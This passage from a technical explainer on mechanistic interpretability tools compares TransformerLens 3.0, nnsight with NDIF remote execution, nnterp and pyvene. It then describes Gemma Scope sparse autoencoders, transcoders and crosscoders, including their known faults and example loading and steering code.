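Only the model's name and the two 12s in the program are specific to GPT-2. The rest of the code works on a Pythia model because the first two major versions of TransformerLens contained a single, general implementation of a transformer. The loader downloaded a model's weights and rearranged them to fit that implementation, so every supported model had the same hook names and array shapes.

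By default the loader also rewrote the weights to make them easier to analyse. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each attention part and each MLP with a step called LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, giving a standardised vector x̂. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. If w and b are the vectors of these learned numbers, the next matrix W computes

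W(w ⊙ x̂ + b) = (W · diag(w)) x̂ + W b

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. TransformerLens "folds" LayerNorm into the next step by storing W · diag(w) as the new matrix and adding W b to that step's constant term. The learned part of LayerNorm then no longer needs separate treatment.

Centring removes quantities that do not affect the model's output probabilities. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream does not change what later layers compute. TransformerLens therefore removes the mean from all the weights that write to the stream. It also shifts the final matrix so that the logits average zero, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Llama models use a simpler rescaling that does not subtract the mean, so centring the stream would change their output.

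These steps are mainly useful for direct logit attribution, a quick alternative to patching. The researcher multiplies one head's output by the final matrix to see how much the head directly adds to the logit of "Mary". Without folding, the result omits the last LayerNorm's learned scaling, and without centring, a head that raises every logit equally appears to favour "Mary". The steps don't change the patching scores above, apart from rounding, because a logit difference cancels anything the two names share.

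Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the work of adding models the biggest problem of the first two versions. Somebody had to write each new architecture into the general implementation, so support lagged behind the models people wanted, and requests piled up. Any difference from the Hugging Face version could also be a bug. For example, an error in how the code handles word positions might leave the model fluent but slightly different inside, and the researcher would then be studying a different model from the one others use. Even a correct reimplementation can round differently from the original, especially with 16-bit numbers. Dumas notes that a reimplementation also cannot use speed-ups written for a particular architecture.

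### TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, reversed the original design. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, wraps the original Hugging Face model. For each architecture, an adapter records which parts of the model's code are the embedding, attention, MLP and normalisation, then attaches hook points with uniform names to them. To add an architecture, a contributor maps the existing code instead of reimplementing it.

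In the patching program, the import and the loading line change and one optional line joins them:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()    # fold and centre the weights, as before
```

According to the TransformerLens migration guide, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work exactly as before. The old hook names still work, but the preferred names now follow a uniform style in which `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`.

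TransformerLens 2.0 launched with support for roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and OLMo. It covers so many models because one adapter serves every model with the same architecture, including the many retrained copies that people upload. A new test suite compares each adapter's output with that of the original model, and a public table shows which models have passed end to end. Before using a model not listed as passing, a researcher would do well to compare a few logits with the Hugging Face version.

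Folding and centring are now optional, and the new loader leaves the weights as the developer published them by default. This change is the most likely to cause mistakes, because an old notebook that switches loaders without the compatibility line will still run, but any step that assumes folded weights, such as direct logit attribution, can give different numbers. The new default is probably better because it makes activations match those from other tools, which matters when a researcher wants to use a feature dictionary that someone else trained on the original activations.

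At launch, Larson was still working out how to split a model across several graphics processors under the new loader, and described support for Mamba and hybrid models as a rough proof of concept. Mamba layers, like the Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmicro, have no attention weights to inspect. The TransformerLens README lists an experimental function that computes an equivalent attention matrix for Mamba-2, which researchers can compare with an ordinary transformer's. The old loader will keep working throughout version 3, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove it.

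### Deferred execution in nnsight

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed nnsight from the start to use a model's original code. The researcher opens a block with `with model.trace(prompt):` and writes instructions inside it. In what is called deferred execution, the model runs only when the block ends, and each instruction takes effect when the model reaches the activation it refers to. The program then discards the intermediate values, except those the researcher has marked with `.save()`.

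Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this with ordinary PyTorch hooks on a small edit to Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the edit sets three of the 14,336 neurons in the MLP of layer 16 to the value 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, so that it produces "lie", for example, instead of "truth". In both versions below, `lm` is the loaded model, `mlp` is the last matrix in that MLP, whose input is the neurons, and `neurons` is the list [394, 5490, 8929]. With PyTorch hooks, the edit takes six lines:

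```python
def set_neurons(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10
handle = mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
tokens = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
result = lm(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

With nnsight, it takes three:

```python
with lm.trace(prompt):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = lm.output.save()
```

The nnsight version is only three lines shorter, and one of those lines just converts text to tokens, which nnsight does itself. A more important difference is that nnsight's edit ends with the block. In PyTorch, a researcher who forgets to call `handle.remove()` leaves the edit in place, and every later run in the notebook uses the edited model without any warning. The difference in code length also grows with the experiment, because each new place in the model needs another function in PyTorch but only another line in nnsight.

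### Getters, setters and the rule against cycles

To separate an experiment from the model, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues represent both as graphs. The model's graph consists of values V, such as the residual stream after layer 5, and operations A, such as the MLP of layer 6. Arrows lead from each value to the operations that use it and from each operation to the value it produces. The researcher's edit is a small graph of its own, with values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

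getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations. A setter carries the researcher's result back to an operation in the model, which uses it in place of the original value. In the three-neuron edit, a getter carries the neuron values to the step that overwrites three of them, and a setter carries the changed vector to the last matrix of the MLP. The researcher's edits form the intervention graph.

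The combined graph must not contain a cycle, so an edit can't use a value that depends on the result of that edit. For example, a researcher can't copy the residual stream after layer 8 into layer 5 during the same run, because layer 5 can't finish without the copy, and layer 8 can't produce it until layer 5 has finished. The researcher can still do the experiment with two runs, saving the activation from layer 8 in the first and inserting it at layer 5 in the second. Activation patching avoids the problem in the same way, because the clean run finishes before the patched run begins.

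Early versions of nnsight recorded the graph using proxies, objects that stood in for activations. In June 2025, NDIF, the team behind the library, announced a preview of version 0.5 that dropped the proxies and allowed any Python code inside the block (NDIF, 2025). According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the guide to version 0.6.2, the library now takes the code out of the block and runs it in a separate thread, a part of the program that can pause on its own. When the code accesses an activation, the thread waits until a PyTorch hook delivers the actual values.

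The rule against cycles is now simpler and slightly stricter. Within a block, the researcher must request activations in the order the model computes them. Requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 raises an error, even if the two requests are unrelated, because layer 2 has already run. The newest release on the Python Package Index is NDIF's *nnsight* 0.8.4, dated 23 November 2026.

### Why the original code can be awkward to use

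Because nnsight leaves the model's code alone, it works with almost any PyTorch network, including image generators, on the day somebody publishes it. But the researcher has to know how that code arranges its activations. These lines patch head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small:

```python
site = model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj
cols = slice(64 * 9, 64 * 10)

with model.trace(clean):
    z = site.input[:, :, cols].save()

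with model.trace(corrupted):
    site.input[:, :, cols] = z
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

GPT-2's code joins the 64-number outputs of all 12 heads into one vector, so the researcher has to work out that head 9 occupies columns 576 to 639. The path `transformer.h` also works only for models with GPT-2's layout. In Llama, the layers are at `model.layers`.

These details can also change without notice. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tuple, a short list whose first item was the array of activations, and researchers wrote `output[0]` to get that array. In version 4.54, the layers began to return the array itself, so `output[0]` selected the first sentence in the batch instead. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

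nnsight's own guides show how this happens. The guide to version 0.6.2 sets a GPT-2 layer to zero with `output[0][:] = 0`, and the guide to version 0.8.4 uses `output[:] = 0`. On the newer version, the older line gives the same result as the newer one for a single prompt, but in a batch of 32 prompts it changes only the first. The measured effect of the edit then shrinks to about a thirty-second of its true size, and a researcher could easily conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

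Dumas wrote nnterp to deal with both problems. It is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives the parts of more than 50 model variants consistent names, so `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma and always returns the array itself. Each time it loads a model, it checks that the activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1 and that an edit changes the output. These checks caught the Hugging Face change on the first day, but Dumas describes them as sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness. Access to attention weights is the most fragile part because it depends on variable names in the original code.

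TransformerLens 3.0 takes much the same approach as nnterp, putting standard names on top of the original model. This removes the main technical reason to choose between exact numbers and a uniform interface. It also makes TransformerLens depend more directly on Hugging Face's code, so its maintainers have to keep up with changes there.

### How NDIF shares one copy of a large model

With either library, a model too large for a researcher's computer has to run elsewhere. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gives researchers remote access to models already loaded in memory. A researcher adds `remote=True` to an nnsight trace, and the same block of code runs on NDIF's machines.

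Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens to a request in the original system:

1. The researcher's computer downloads the model's structure from Hugging Face, without the weights, and can check the shapes of the arrays before sending anything.
2. It turns the intervention graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the graph to the machines that hold the model. If the model is too big for one machine, every machine gets the whole graph and applies it to its own part of the weights.
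4. NDIF runs the model with the edits and sends back only the values marked with `.save()`.

Calculating the logit difference inside the block saves a lot of data transfer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token in its residual stream, so at two bytes per number, the stream after every layer comes to about 4 megabytes per token. For 32 sentences of 15 tokens, the researcher would have to download about 2 gigabytes of activations, compared with 32 numbers for the logit differences. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, could not run users' edits on its servers, so they had to download the activations, change them and send them back.

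Many researchers can share one copy of a model because each edit applies only to its own request and leaves the stored model unchanged. Users can't access the stored parameters, so experiments that change weights use a copy of them. An ordinary supercomputing centre instead assigns whole machines to one researcher at a time, who must load the model before starting and leaves the processors idle while thinking about the results. The developer of a restricted model still controls who can use it, because a user who can't download the model's structure from Hugging Face can't send a request.

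Anthropic's Garcon could not share models in this way. It ran whatever code a researcher sent, so one person's mistake could have affected another's experiment, and each user needed a separate copy. The intervention graph avoided this danger because it could contain only operations that nnsight supported, such as tensor arithmetic, which can't delete files. nnsight now accepts any Python code, so safe sharing also depends on the server restricting what that code can do.

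In its instructions for new users, NDIF says it hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and also mentions DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* labels the 8B and 70B Llama models "hot" and the 405B model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 "warm", which presumably means that the two largest take some time to load. The hardware listed on the same page would explain this. One machine has eight H200 processors with about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, and six smaller machines have four A40 processors each. Llama 405B needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek R1 needs at least 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so the largest machine can hold either model but not both.

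All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, since Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited researchers to test swapping models in and out of memory, with the aim of letting users run any model from Hugging Face. NDIF's newer site, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, advertises on-demand loading of models "including checkpoints" and shows the more recent gpt-oss-20B. Loading checkpoints on demand would be especially useful for a suite like Olmo 3, where a researcher might want to run one test on 20 checkpoints of a 32B model.

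According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded machines are open only to people who use them for research or teaching and have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can install the free server software on their own machines, but they have to pay for the processors.

### Which library suits which experiment

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a narrower library that represents an edit as a list of settings (which layer, which part, what kind of change) instead of as code. A researcher can save those settings with the model and upload both, so another group can load the edited model directly. The library also supports recurrent networks, which reuse the same component at every time step. An ordinary hook would run at every step, but pyvene counts the steps and makes the edit only at the chosen one.

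Its most distinctive feature is edits that learn. In one example, Wu and colleagues looked for the place where Pythia 6.9B represents gender, using short sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". They trained a direction r, a vector of length 1, and swapped only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h_new = h + r (rᵀh′ − rᵀh)

Here h is the activation from a sentence with a woman's name, and h′ is the activation from a sentence with a man's name. Training adjusts r until the swap makes the model output "he" instead of "she". The swap worked well at only some layers and positions. Wu and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read gender from the activations, and it scored 100% almost everywhere. So the information was present in many places where the model did not seem to use it, which the probe alone could not have shown.

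Baukit, which David Bau released in 2022, is a small set of tools for reading and editing activations on a local machine. Bau later helped create nnsight, which does the same and can also run models remotely.

| Library | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Studying individual heads in small and medium-sized models; learning the field | Use of several processors was unsettled when 3.0 came out |
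| nnsight | Very large models through NDIF; networks that are not language models | The researcher must know each model's layout |
| nnterp | Running one experiment on several model families | Less access to the inside of attention and MLP parts |
| pyvene | Edits that learn; recurrent networks; sharing edited models | Complicated edits run slowly, and it lacks support for very large models |
| baukit | Short experiments and older code on a local machine | No remote runs |

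Speed is rarely a reason to choose one library over another, since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured similar patching times for most combinations of library and model. TransformerLens is probably the best start for a newcomer, because the ARENA course, a widely used set of interpretability exercises, teaches with it and includes the Mary and John study. A researcher who expects to move to a 70B or 405B model has good reason to start with nnsight or nnterp, to avoid rewriting the experiment later.

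### Who maintains the libraries

TransformerLens has depended on a few individuals. Nanda created it and later handed it to Bryce Meyer, who designed most of version 3.0. When Meyer needed to step back, Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026 and finished the release two months later. Larson, a software engineer, had worked with Meyer before and had contributed to the library since autumn 2025. The handover went smoothly largely because Meyer happened to know someone suitable.

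Funding for version 3.0 was modest. On Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of work on the new loader and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had been contributing for a year. The full goal was $30,000, which would have supported Meyer's work for the rest of 2025. Ai2's estimated cost for one training run of its 32B reasoning model was about 100 times that amount. Nanda suggested the application and paid for the two months, and he disclosed that several of his own projects stood to benefit. Meyer later reported having enough funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

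The two-month grant led to a test version of the loader, as intended, but the finished release came out only in April 2026. By then, Meyer estimated that the test version had long covered 90% of what people did with version 2. Supporting the remaining 10% took months, as is common with software that many people already rely on. Such work is also hard to fund through short grants, because donors notice new features more easily than they notice that old notebooks still run.

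NDIF has larger and more formal support. A US National Science Foundation award funds NDIF and nnsight, and the foundation also funds the Illinois computing system that NDIF runs on. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also thank Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and Manifund donors for their support. The project has a team at Northeastern, advertises paid jobs and runs a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

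NDIF also costs much more to run than a library, since somebody must keep the processors on and the models loaded. If TransformerLens lost its funding, installed copies would keep working until a change in Hugging Face's code broke them. nnsight would still run on a researcher's own machine if NDIF lost its award, but a group without large processors could no longer repeat its experiments on Llama 405B.

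## What is in a released feature dictionary such as Gemma Scope?

TransformerLens and nnsight return an activation as a list of unlabeled numbers, with 2,304 per token in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. A feature dictionary rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions, many of which a person can name. Gemma Scope provides feature dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 provides them for the newer Gemma 3 models.

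### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition. As *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a model represents each concept as a direction and fits in far more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

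Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers for three concepts: sport, French text and money. It could use these directions:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (0, 1)  d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8)

The second number is high for both French text and text about money, so a list of texts that raise it would look jumbled. Each direction still has a single meaning, but nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large sample of activations without labels.

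### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which gives every latent a strength, and a decoder, which adds the latents back together. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use, the two steps are

f(x) = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f(x) lists the strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and there are many more latents than numbers in x. JumpReLU keeps a score if it is above the latent's threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the thresholds, the matrices and the constant terms b_enc and b_dec.

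Suppose training has found the three directions above, the encoder uses the same directions, the constant terms are zero and every threshold is 1.8.

| What the text contains | Activation x | Encoder scores | Strengths f(x) | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport at strength 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0, −1.8) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Sport at 3, French at 2 | (3, 2) | (3, 2, −0.2) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2) |
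| Money at 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) | (−1.2, 1.6, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| Money at 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When money is present at strength 2, French scores 1.6 only because the two directions overlap. Older SAEs used plain ReLU, which removes only negative scores. With these weights, ReLU would keep the false French signal and reconstruct (−1.2, 3.2). The threshold removes that signal, but it also removes the real money signal when money is present at strength 1.

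Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds λ for each active latent. For the text with both sport and French, the loss is 2λ. Dropping the French latent would lower the penalty by λ but add an error of 2² = 4, so keeping it gives a lower loss when λ is below 4. The number of active latents doesn't change smoothly when a threshold moves, so training has to use an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

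Neither part of the loss measures whether a latent makes sense to a person. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will also be meaningful, and several known faults arise when they are not.

### What Gemma Scope contains

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the combined outputs of the attention heads (before multiplication by W_O), the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, and each of the three sites has dictionaries of two sizes. That makes (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 SAEs, which matches the "more than 400" in the main release. Most come in several versions with different numbers of active latents, so the full count is over 2,000.

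Dictionary sizes range from about 16,000 latents to a million, though the largest cover only a few layers. The 27B model has dictionaries for the residual stream at three layers. The release also includes one set of transcoders for the 2B model and a series of residual-stream SAEs that differ only in size, for studying the effect of dictionary size. Training used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

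Almost all of these dictionaries were trained on base models. Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs at three layers of the 9B chat model and compared them with the base model's SAEs on the chat model's own answers. The base model's SAEs disrupted the chat model's predictions almost as little as the specially trained ones did, so a researcher studying refusals in Gemma 2 could start with the base SAEs.

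### Three measures of quality

Lieberum and colleagues publish three measurements for their dictionaries.

- L0 is the average number of active latents per token. A lower L0 gives a shorter description to read.
- Added loss, or delta loss, is the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the real activation x during a run.
- Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the guess.

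The four activations in the table have an average L0 of 1. Their total squared error is 1, all of it from the faint money signal. Guessing the mean would give an error of 17.75, so the FVU is 1/17.75, or about 6%.

Allowing more active latents improves the other two measures, so the release includes several versions of each dictionary. FVU counts all errors of the same size equally, while added loss depends on whether later layers use what is missing. At similar FVU, residual-stream SAEs add more loss than SAEs for a single attention or MLP output. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because all information from earlier layers passes through the residual stream, whereas one MLP adds only a small part of it. The dictionaries did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament texts, probably because their training text was mostly English.

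A low FVU can also be misleading. Many models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, often at the first token, and most of the variance then lies along one direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance,

FVU = w · FVU_main + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

If the main direction accounts for 90% of the variance (w = 0.9) and is reconstructed perfectly, an FVU of 2% means that 20% of the remaining variance is missing. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the main direction was typically 2.1 times the overall FVU. In the original Gemma Scope, the two were nearly equal, so comparing the releases by FVU alone would make the newer one look better than it is.

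### Splitting and absorption

Besides adding new concepts, a larger dictionary can split a broad latent from a smaller one into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a small example in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of the 2B model, where latent 7112 responds to words that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to words that begin with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, since a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

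Feature absorption is worse because it is hard to see. In a dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with "S". It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fires instead. It points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it fires so strongly that it adds about as much of that direction as latent 6510 normally would. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

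This arrangement lowers the loss. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the other properties of "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is p + c. Separate latents for p and c reconstruct it perfectly with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. One latent that points along (p + c)/√2 and fires at strength √2 also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of only λ. The "S" latent must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain p twice. The penalty can be reduced in the same way whenever one concept always occurs with another.

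Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the Gemma Scope latents matched a simple linear probe, trained with labels, at recognising first letters. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to fire on some deceptive texts, and reading the texts on which it does fire would not reveal the ones it misses.

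### Different latents from different seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, so what it learns depends partly on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

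The latents that fail to recur may matter less than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and each has little effect alone. They also seem to reflect real structure, because training with different seeds recovers the same small group of dimensions but divides it into latents differently.

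Delisle and Tan found an exception in models with massive activations. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did most damage had no match in a second dictionary, because each SAE represented the one dominant direction with a different set of latents. A researcher who studied the top latents would mostly have been studying latents specific to one training seed. The problem did not appear in the SAEs they trained on Gemma 2, where 87% of the top 50 recurred for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B. For affected models, they suggest excluding latents that align even slightly with the dominant direction from the ranking, which needs no retraining.

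### Gemma Scope 2 and Matryoshka training

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025, although it had by then made basic SAE research a lower priority. The release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all ten models. Four layers in each model, at depths of 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%, have a wider choice of sparsity levels and dictionary sizes, up to a million latents.

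The chat dictionaries are probably the most useful addition for alignment research, since refusals and flattery are mainly behaviours of chat models. McDougall and colleagues trained the base model's dictionaries further on conversations made up of user prompts from public collections and Gemma's own replies. Starting from the base dictionaries makes it easier to compare a latent before and after chat training.

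The new SAEs also use a version of Matryoshka training, a method that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed to reduce absorption. It arranges the latents in nested groups, like Russian dolls, and each group must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

L = Σ_m ‖x − (W_dec[first m latents] · f[first m latents] + b_dec)‖²

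In the main experiment, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The experiment limited the number of active latents directly, so this loss needs no λ term. If the "S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later, the smallest group does not include the "short" latent. Absorption still saves an active latent, but the hole it leaves in the "S" latent now makes that group's reconstruction worse.

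On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train, which looks like a good trade for most uses. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for some of its dictionaries, so users can check whether a latent recurs.

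In its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind says the technique resolved "certain flaws" in the first release. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious and list its effect on feature splitting as an open question. Their main evaluations do not include an absorption rate, so the best evidence for the improvement is still the experiment on Gemma 2.

### Transcoders and skip connections

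An SAE on the output of an MLP shows which features the MLP wrote but not how it computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that this computation is hard to trace because a feature is typically a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A transcoder avoids the neurons by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of latents.

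Connections between transcoder latents are simple. Suppose latent i in one layer fires at strength f_i and adds f_i · d_i to the residual stream. Latent j in a later layer computes its score with its own encoder vector e_j. If the researcher holds the attention patterns and the rescaling steps fixed, the direct contribution of i to the score of j is

f_i · (e_j · d_i)

The product e_j · d_i, between the encoder vector of latent j and the decoder vector of latent i, depends only on the weights. If the product is 0.5 and latent i has an activation of 3, latent i adds 1.5 to the score of latent j. A researcher can therefore follow a chain of latents through the model without examining thousands of neurons at each step.

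Part of what an MLP does is close to a plain matrix multiplication, and an ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on imitating it. A skip transcoder has a separate matrix for that part:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The transcoders in the first Gemma Scope added more loss than SAEs on the MLP outputs with the same number of active latents. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error at the same sparsity. However, the part of the output that passes through W_skip has no latents, so it remains unlabelled.

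### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A feature often stays in the residual stream for many layers, or several MLPs build it together. Separate SAEs then find it again in each layer, perhaps split differently, and the researcher has to work out which latents represent the same feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which use one set of latents for several layers.

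The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover the four selected layers of each model. They are "weakly causal", meaning that each latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones, but never earlier ones:

x̂_m = b_m + Σ_{l ≤ m} W_{l→m} f_l

Here f_l lists the strengths of the latents that read from layer l, and W_{l→m} holds their directions in layer m. The restriction prevents a latent from using a later layer to explain an earlier one. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper, reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers, on average, drive each latent, even though its directions are spread across many. The weakly causal design deliberately reads from a single layer, so this finding raises a concern about crosscoders in general but does not show a specific fault in Gemma Scope 2.

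A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLPs. Each latent reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and draws an attribution graph of how the active latents affect one another and the answer. If a feature grows over five layers, a cross-layer transcoder can show it as one latent instead of the chain of five similar latents that separate transcoders may show. McDougall and colleagues confirmed on Gemma 3 1B that cross-layer transcoders need fewer latents than separate ones to account for the same share of the influence on an answer.

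In a cross-layer transcoder, the number of direction matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it needs 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 matrices, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

The shorter graphs may also be wrong. Suppose the model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder can learn a latent for A that writes both B and C directly. Its output is still correct, and it uses one fewer latent, but the graph no longer shows that C depends on B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published in 2026, demonstrates this in a toy model with a known answer and finds early signs of it in real language models. This matters a great deal in safety work, because researchers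 often need to know whether a model went through a particular intermediate step. Editing the supposed intermediate feature in the real model is a good way to check.

### Loading a dictionary, looking up a latent and steering

For steering, or for finding features connected with a behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests the residual-stream SAEs at the four selected layers, with 262,000 latents and a medium L0 of 30 to 60. For circuit tracing, it suggests the skip transcoders for all layers, probably with only 16,000 latents each, because the compute needed to build graphs rises quickly with dictionary size.

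SAELens, an open library for training and using SAEs, downloads a dictionary by name. In the program below, `model` is the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, loaded with TransformerLens, and the user chooses `prompt`, `latent` and `alpha`. The program uses a small dictionary to keep the download short.

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

folder = "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post"
name = "layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium"
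site = "blocks.17.hook_resid_post"
sae, cfg, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(release=folder, sae_id=name)

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
strengths = sae.encode(cache[site])      # strength of every latent at every token
print(strengths[0, -1].topk(10))         # ten strongest latents at the last token

def steer(resid, hook):
    return resid + alpha * sae.W_dec[latent]
steered = model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[(site, steer)])
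```

The layer in the dictionary's name must match the hook point, because a dictionary for layer 17 would still return numbers for layer 16, but they would be meaningless. The sample code on the download page, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, tries to load layer 12 from this folder, but the four selected layers of the 4B model are 9, 17, 22 and 29. Users of the original transcoders also need to check the model's normalisation weights, because Lieberum and colleagues trained the transcoders on a model with these weights folded, which TransformerLens 3.0 no longer does by default.

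The program prints only the latents' index numbers. To find out what a latent responds to, the researcher can look up its number on Neuronpedia, a free website with a page for each latent. The page highlights the tokens that activate the latent in passages from a text collection, and usually includes a short explanation written by a language model. For example, one latent in Google DeepMind's announcement activates on words such as "defrauding" and "Nigerian Prince", and its label is "Online scams and fraudulent emails". Visitors can also search the explanations for a topic to find related latents.

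Each explanation of a latent is a guess, so McDougall and colleagues tested theirs. They gave a language model the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and asked it which passages activate the latent. Explanations of latents that fire rarely scored slightly better than explanations of latents that fire often. Gemma Scope 2 therefore adds a training penalty on frequent latents, and an aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

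Even a good explanation describes only when a latent fires. Steering tests what its direction does to the model's output:

h′ = h + αd

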